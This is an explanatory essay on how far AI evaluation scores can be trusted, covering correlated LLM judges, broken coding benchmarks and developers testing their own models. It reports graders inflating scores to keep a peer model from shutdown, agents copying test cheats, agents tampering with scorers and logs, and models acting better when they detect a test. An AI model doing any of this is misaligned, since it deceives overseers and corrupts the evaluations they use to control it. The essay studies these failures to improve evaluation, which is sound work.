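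That result doesn't fully separate bias from quality, because it uses the share of accepted answers that are correct, which depends on how good the graded model is. With the medical grader's error rates of 5% and 20%, 24% of the answers it accepts are wrong if the model's true score is 40%, but only 5% are wrong if the true score is 80%. The grader would look more lenient toward the weaker model even though it treated both the same way. The correlations are therefore only suggestive evidence that shared errors make a judge too lenient.

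Judges from different companies can have the same main weakness. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which made up at least 48% of each judge's errors and two thirds of the errors across all judges.

### Panels and judges from other vendors

Using judges from several companies reduces the influence of any one judge's self-preference, but the benefit depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into a number of independent votes:

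effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, all k votes count in full, and if φ is 1, the panel is worth a single vote.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the reference label. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges provided the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

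The best single judge did about as well as the panel on that dataset (71.8%) and better on two others, but a tester needs reference labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was still better than a judge picked at random. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "error" may be a defensible interpretation. The correlation was just as high on a test of predicting which of two answers people prefer, so it isn't limited to one kind of question.

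These findings also limit what a unanimous verdict can prove in other studies, including the one from the three-company panel in the rubric-training experiment.

Giving more weight to better judges sometimes helps. Kuai and colleagues raised a three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2% by reducing the weight of judges whose errors overlapped with each other's or the graded model's. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so adjusting for shared errors added only 0.1 percentage points. In Kohli's experiments, weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlated errors.

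A stricter remedy is to exclude judges from the graded model's own vendor. In Apartsin and Aperstein's system, a pool of models writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers, but no model grades answers from its own vendor's models. This rules out self-preference and family preference within a vendor. It doesn't rule out preference leakage, because one company's model may have trained on another's output, and it can't remove errors that every vendor's models share. It can also make comparisons less fair, because when several vendors have models both answering and judging, each vendor's models face a different set of judges, and one set may be more lenient.

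The same system can give less weight to judges that often disagree with the rest. This works well against a judge that answers at random. In a test with known answers, the weighted ranking of 13 models closely matched the true one. But the system could also discount a judge that is right when the others share a mistake. On one of Kohli's datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2% of the time and the full panel 77.7%.

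Panel membership also affects results. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge shared a family with one of the two models it was comparing, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Favouritism does not explain all of this difference, since simply dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

### Whether a grader and a graded model could collude

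None of the biases above requires a grader to have an aim. The argument that a grader might collude with the model it grades does, and it needs four premises:

1. The grader recognises that it is grading a copy, a relative or another AI system that it is disposed to help.
2. The two share an aim that conflicts with accurate grading.
3. They have a way to act on it.
4. Nobody detects it.

There is good evidence that LLM judges can recognise their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Ansari and colleagues, found this in tasks such as news summaries. In many systems the judge doesn't need this ability, because the prompt names the models. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing the names from everything an AI supervisor reads. That might prevent favouritism that depends on knowing which model wrote an answer, but it does little about a preference for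 familiar writing.

Evidence for a shared aim comes mainly from experiments on "peer-preservation", in which a model acts to protect another AI agent from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reported it in all eight models tested. In one scenario, a model grades 20 of another agent's outputs, and a low score will lead to that agent's shutdown. The researchers chose outputs that an accurate grader would fail. Graders inflated the scores without being asked to protect the agent, and did so more when the prompt described a history of good cooperation. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct. The article's most striking figure, 99.7%, is for disabling a shutdown mechanism, not for grading.

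A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five of these models. It ran each condition 50 times, enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. It also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the agent. This suggests that the models are generally reluctant to harm whoever is being graded, rather than loyal to other AI systems.

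The cause of peer-preservation is still unknown. Kahn reports that the original researchers' possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the research, describes the term as a label for observed behaviour and does not claim genuine intent.

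Whatever the cause, these experiments don't show collusion as defined here, because none shows the grader and the graded agent working toward a shared end. The grader acted in the agent's favour, but the agent had no part in the deception, since the researchers had prepared its outputs in advance.

A grader can act through its verdict, which decides the outcome. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) observed models in simulations mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. They deliberately searched for such failures, so their examples show that models can do this but not how often they would in ordinary use. The idea that a graded model would adapt its answers to a grader's willingness to help is conjecture.

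Kahn reported that some models graded accurately when they appeared to expect human monitoring and inflated the scores when they did not, so a check that the grader can recognise might miss the problem. But the researchers detected the inflation because they knew the correct scores. Doctors who regrade a random sample of medical answers after the grader has finished could detect it in the same way, without needing to know whether collusion, self-preference or a shared mistake caused it. No study described here shows collusion that escapes detection by such a check.

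### Why contagious cheating is different

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

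When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the main team experiment, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%). Cheating varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

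The cheating spread without collusion with a grader. In most of the experiments the grader was a set of software tests, which can't have an aim. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still went on to cheat. Agents didn't seem to need an agreement with each other either. When the cheating agent sent a message endorsing its method, 53 of 84 teammates cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

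Vaid suggests two simpler explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and the record also gives them working code to imitate. The experiments support both. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied a method they had seen work.

The spread of cheating also had limits. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

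Contagion does, however, undermine the independence of agents' results from one another, which evaluations also rely on. When 16 agents work separately and all pass a test, their results provide 16 pieces of evidence about the model. If 15 of them copied a cheat from the first, the results provide little more than one piece of evidence, and a single mistake by the grader produces 16 wrong results.

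## Whether the scoring software records what happened

Even if the medical grader were accurate, robust and unrelated to the graded model, the 50% could still be wrong. The software around the grader might lose a reply or compare it with another question's reference answer. Scoring integrity means that the recorded score is the result of applying the stated rule to what the model did. A better grader can't restore it, because the fault lies in the tests, the answer key, the code that extracts answers, or the environment the model works in.

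When safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. A tester who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Most published audits concern SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks for AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps). Each task describes a real problem in a public software project. The agent changes the code, and the grader runs tests that the agent is not supposed to see. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which engineers screened for faults in 2024. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

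### Graders that reject right answers

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. In December 2025 its team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5's score had risen from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. A different scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, raised the score to 78%, and corrections to the grading accounted for the remaining increase.

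The grader accepted any number within a range calculated from three runs the team had done by hand. When all three runs gave the same result, the range was a single point, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to fail an answer. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. The team marked eight tasks correct by hand and removed a ninth because its data had disappeared from the web.

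These faults were hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to have a correct answer rejected. The team sensibly recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand. However, rechecking only failures can raise a score but not lower it, because undeserved passes go unchecked.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one implementation. One test, for example, required a function name that was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

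OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, those 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models still passed faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model used knowledge of a later release of the software in its written reasoning to supply a detail missing from the task description. Such a test rewards a model for having seen the answer in training.

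OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher's final review, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least about ten points of it came from broken tasks.

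### Graders that accept wrong answers

*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent could pass tasks on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, by doing nothing. Tests that check too little are usually harder to spot than this. SWE-bench uses tests that the projects' own programmers wrote to confirm one particular fix, rather than to catch every incorrect fix.

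In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to strengthen these tests. They added tests for relevant code that the originals never ran, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and wrote further tests to catch them. One task required the agent to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches (proposed code changes) passed without the conversion.

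The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The first-place agent dropped to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Those corrected scores are accurate only if the new tests are right. Yu and colleagues checked the tests against the original human fix and had three language models vote on whether alternative fixes were equivalent to it. A correct patch that solves the problem in an unexpected way could still fail the tests. *What's in a Benchmark* (2026) cites lower estimates from two earlier studies, 7.8% and 12.75%, though those studies covered fewer agents. In Zhang's training experiment, only about half of the programs that failed extra tests were wrong. If the same were true here, the leading agent's corrected score would be about 70%.

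Both kinds of error can occur in one benchmark. The company Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the results. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports a wrong verdict in "roughly one-third" of trials. The two rates add up to about that figure, so they are probably shares of all trials. In that case the errors lowered the average score by about 15 points.

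Datacurve has a rival benchmark to promote, and its reference labels came from a model. But OpenAI's engineers found a similar balance when they reviewed tasks instead of trials. For 9.4% of tasks, the most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. For about 25%, it was one of several other faults, most of which make correct answers fail.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than many programmers would apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review patches to their projects that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, but OpenAI's audit suggests that some of those were acceptable.

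### Graders that the graded model can read or alter

Even correct tests produce a misleading score if the agent can look up the answer. SWE-bench's problems are especially vulnerable to this because programmers fixed them years ago and the fixes are public. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a language model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, working on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved the known fix from the web or from the project's stored history.

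Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, a model from Jain's own company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

A model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%) but lost only 14 points without access, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks unaided. Some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of documentation that a programmer would legitimately consult. The effect on comparisons between models is clearer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by more than half, from 14.8 points to 6.0.

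An agent may also be able to change the score itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It may use only what a model could see and do during a normal run. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, without solving any tasks.

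BenchJack reported 219 flaws of eight kinds. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The two kinds that most often affected every task were an environment shared by the agent and grader, and a grader that relied on output the agent could change. Other benchmarks left the answers where the agent could access them or let the grader run code the agent supplied.

The near-perfect scores show how easily these benchmarks can be exploited. They aren't evidence that developers' published scores came from such methods, though at least one partly did. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories.

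### Testing a verifier before training

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to verifiers so that developers can find faults before a model trains on them. The study's tasks were arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, such as one that sends email.

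For each kind, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a strict one, and generated wrong answers of known types, such as arithmetic answers that mentioned the right number but ended with a different one. Ray then added the missing checks to the faulty verifier one at a time.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted at first | Check that removed the most | Accepted with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
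| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer (100 to 28) | 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Check the values in the request (374 to 187) | 0 |
| Python functions | 55 of 100 | Ignore printed text and test the returned value (55 to 26) | 0 |

Adding the checks separately shows which ones matter. For instance, rejecting contradictory final answers caught no arithmetic errors that requiring a marked answer had missed.

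The zeros are unsurprising, because Ray planted the faults and designed the strict verifiers to catch them. A trial on existing software is more informative, but its results are ambiguous. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All ten contained the right number but did not present it as the final answer in the required form, so a less strict tester might call them correct. Another program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the trial doesn't show whether it would catch a wrong tool call in the proper format.

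Ray also ran two simple search procedures that favoured whatever the verifier rewarded. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, they earned about 97% of the possible reward, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% to 17% of their answers. The searches chose from fixed templates, and Ray did not train a language model, so these figures don't predict how fast one would find the same faults.

A fuzzing set also needs right answers in unusual forms. Ray's arithmetic set included some, but the tool-call and Python sets contained only wrong answers, so they could not expose a verifier that was too strict. Overly strict verifiers are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of answers mathematically identical to the reference.

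### Models that maintain their own tests

Developers increasingly use models to build and repair the software that tests them. In the system card, the report it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "extensively" to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities.

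Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims, and said it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. The objection is strongest against the claim about evidence, because some of the tests that found no such aims may have run on software the model had helped repair. The argument about training doesn't depend on that software in the same way, but outsiders can't easily check it.

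A model can distort its own evaluation even if it has no aims. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A team that asks a model why a score is so low will also tend to find faults that raise the score when fixed, as the CORE-Bench team did when it rechecked failures.

Models also make mistakes when they repair tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the process led by AI agents found tests that checked too little in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers found them in 9.4%. The agents therefore missed more of these faults, which inflate scores. Nothing suggests that they did so deliberately, but the difference is a good reason to have people check the same tests.

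### Repairs and their costs

Isolation keeps the answers, the grader and its records out of the agent's reach. Wang and colleagues found that it is hard to add later. After they had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. One round of patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had features such as strong separation between agent and grader. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on all four and to zero on two. BenchJack found no more exploits on those two, but a more capable agent might.

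For the other benchmarks, isolation requires a redesign. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, because programmers search the web and read a project's history at work. Jain suggests that testers decide which behaviour they want to measure and state what access the agent had.

Reading transcripts can reveal how an agent earned its score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Human review takes a lot of labour. OpenAI's engineers carried out 1,430 reviews for SWE-Bench Pro alone, five for each of 286 suspect tasks. A model can read far more, but it is another LLM judge with its own error rates, and it finds the problem only after the run. The agent must also be unable to alter the transcript. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026)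 summarises METR and Redwood Research's finding that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 security test had tried to learn how they were being scored, get cheats past the scorer and tamper with logs.

Publishing the scoring code lets outsiders look for faults. The CORE-Bench team corrected its grading after Nicholas Carlini, who was not part of the team, reported the errors. But published tests and answers can end up in training data. OpenAI examined three frontier models, each from a different company, and found that all of them could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

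A benchmark's owners can publish the code and keep the tests private, but then outsiders can't check the tests, and many of the faults described here were in the tests. The CORE-Bench team kept a second set of papers private, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page offers its transcripts in encrypted form, which makes them less likely to end up in training data. Corrections also make scores harder to compare. Opus 4.5's 95% isn't comparable with the scores of earlier models until someone regrades their answers by the same rules.

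## What readers take on trust when developers test their own models

The developer in the medical case chose which version of the model to test, which settings to use and which result to put in the press release. Checking the grader and the code can't show whether those choices were fair. A reader who relies on a developer's report about its own model depends on four premises:

1. The version the developer tested is the one people use.
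2. The test drew out what the model can do.
3. The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
4. The developer reported the unfavourable runs as well as the favourable ones.

The score a developer wants depends on the test. A high score on medical questions helps to sell the model. On a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, a low score removes an obstacle to release, so the developer has less reason to try hard to get a high one.

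### Whether the tested version is the one people use

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score was the second highest on the board, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When the leaderboard's operators added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

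Meta described the entry in its announcement as an experimental chat version, and developers routinely build variants for different purposes. The operators replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they tightened their rules. Naming the exact version largely solves the problem when outsiders can run it.

Outsiders can't repeat a developer's tests on models that the company keeps for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic included Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, so readers learned that it existed, but they couldn't rerun the tests.

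### Whether the test drew out what the model can do

A score shows that a model can do at least that well with the setup used in the test. That may be enough to advertise the model, but a claim that it is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit on what it can do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with one scaffold and 78% with another, using the same weights, so a first score can fall far below what a model can do.

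Advertised scores can be too high if the developer gives the model help that customers don't get. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power per problem or a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested.

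When tests become too easy, developers may turn to weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

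METR (2026) judged this evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are often poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

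A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's written reasoning suggested that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" of questions also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading, but that added confidence depended on the answers being true.

### Who owns the test

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch made the funding public only around the time OpenAI announced o3's score, because its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

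Nothing shows that OpenAI broke this agreement, and the gap between 25% and 10% has several ordinary explanations. But a developer that has seen a test can benefit even without training on its answers, for example by choosing training data that covers the same branches of mathematics. Readers who don't know about the access can't allow for that. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those than on equally hard problems whose solutions the company had, that would suggest the access had inflated its score.

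### Whether the model behaves in the test as it does in use

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of conduct, such as those that check whether a model deceives its user. If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the test will show misbehaviour in only 2% of cases, however many it contains.

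Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can answer that question when asked may not consider it unprompted, but Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked that it might be in a test. It could have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

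Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. The later o3 experiment with invented documents supports the same conclusion, since the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

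Developers have responded by making tests more realistic and by checking a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, but the problem remains open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report also describes automated monitoring of models as employees use them. If a model misbehaves more often in that work than in comparable tests, the tests are misleading. This check avoids much of the problem, but only for behaviour that the monitoring can detect and that is common enough to appear in the records.

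### Whether the developer reported the unfavourable runs

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. Some variants really are better, but choosing the highest score also selects for lucky results. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received scores 17 points apart.

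Suppose the developer builds 27 model variants, each with a true accuracy of 50% on questions like those in the medical test, and tests each one on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of the 27 will be about two standard deviations above the average, so the developer can expect to announce a score of about 53% for a model no better than the rest. The usual 95% confidence interval does not correct for the other 26 attempts.

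The leaderboard's operators objected that every developer could test variants before release. They also said that voting continues after release, so new votes reduce the effect of a lucky start. The second point is a good answer for a live leaderboard, though a press release gives only the score on a particular day. For a fixed test, the equivalent remedy is to rerun the winning variant on new questions and report the second score.

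Developers do sometimes publish safety results that reflect badly on them. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed a failure in its protections against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not covered conversations with contractors for eleven months.

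Admissions like these make a report more credible, but they can't show that it is complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public report can't check whether that condition holds.

### The August 2026 risk report

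Outsiders did get to compare the public text with a fuller private version for one part of the August report, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy treats this speedup as a warning sign once it reaches a threshold. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and that AI be a plausible cause of the increase.

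In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

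In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold by then.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and the public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But the public version reduced an estimate close to the threshold to a plain "not yet". The admission of lower confidence softened this but didn't show readers how close the estimate was.

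METR spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

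METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) based its main measurement on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish, and judged that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before.

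That estimate describes October, so it can't by itself prove that the August statement was wrong. Its baseline also differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If part of METR's baseline period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the increase will look larger than it would under the policy. The private report is stronger evidence about August.

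Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's publication. At the start of November, its amended share prospectus said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before that announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But by the same rule, an August estimate just below two was already nearly enough if Anthropic expected its next models to speed up research further.

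In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions on acceleration. White defended withholding the evidence on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The letter does not address the wording of the August report.

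Anthropic also controlled the test. It wrote the threshold, revised it shortly before the August report, collected the data and decided whether it had crossed that threshold.

### When a developer's own test stopped a release

Internal tests can also lead a developer to shelve a model, which is expensive. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

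Delaying a flagship model costs money and helps rivals, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect what it sells. It doesn't show how many faults the tests miss, because a model that detected the tests and behaved well during them would have passed, and the public would not have learned of the problem.

### What reporting standards can repair

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model repeatedly during training, when faults are easiest to fix, and they have the records and people needed to interpret the results. Even with unusually broad access, METR worked from documents and interviews and did not try Anthropic's unreleased models. Its review of the August report appeared almost three months after the report. Some tests also involve details that nobody should publish, such as the steps a model got right when asked about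 a biological weapon.

Reporting standards could make the first and last premises much safer to accept. A developer can name the exact version, settings and safeguards it tested, and say how these differ from what customers get. It can register its tests and pass marks in advance, then report every variant and run. It can also disclose who paid for a test and who saw the answers. It can do all of this without publishing dangerous details.

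Disclosure helps less with the second premise. A developer can state which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how much computing power it used. Experts can then judge whether the developer made a serious effort, but they can't rule out that a better scaffold would have raised the score. Disclosure helps least with the third premise, because the developer may not know whether its model recognised the test.

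Each of these disclosures also comes from the developer. If a developer ran 27 variants and reported three, the report would look complete, and only someone with access to the developer's records could find the other 24.

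## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside reviewer could find a developer's 24 unreported runs only by seeing the right records. In the medical case, the developer says an outside organisation reviewed its tests. That could mean three people spent two months with the training logs, or one person read a draft over a weekend. The value of the review depends on what the reviewers could see and what they were free to say afterwards.

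Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. For someone reading the published result, it helps to split the first part in two and add the right to publish:

- The model: which versions the evaluator can test, whether before or after release, and with or without safeguards.
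- Reasoning and internals: whether the evaluator sees only the answers, or also the model's written reasoning and the numbers inside it.
- Documents and staff: training records, internal test results, and conversations with the people who did the work.
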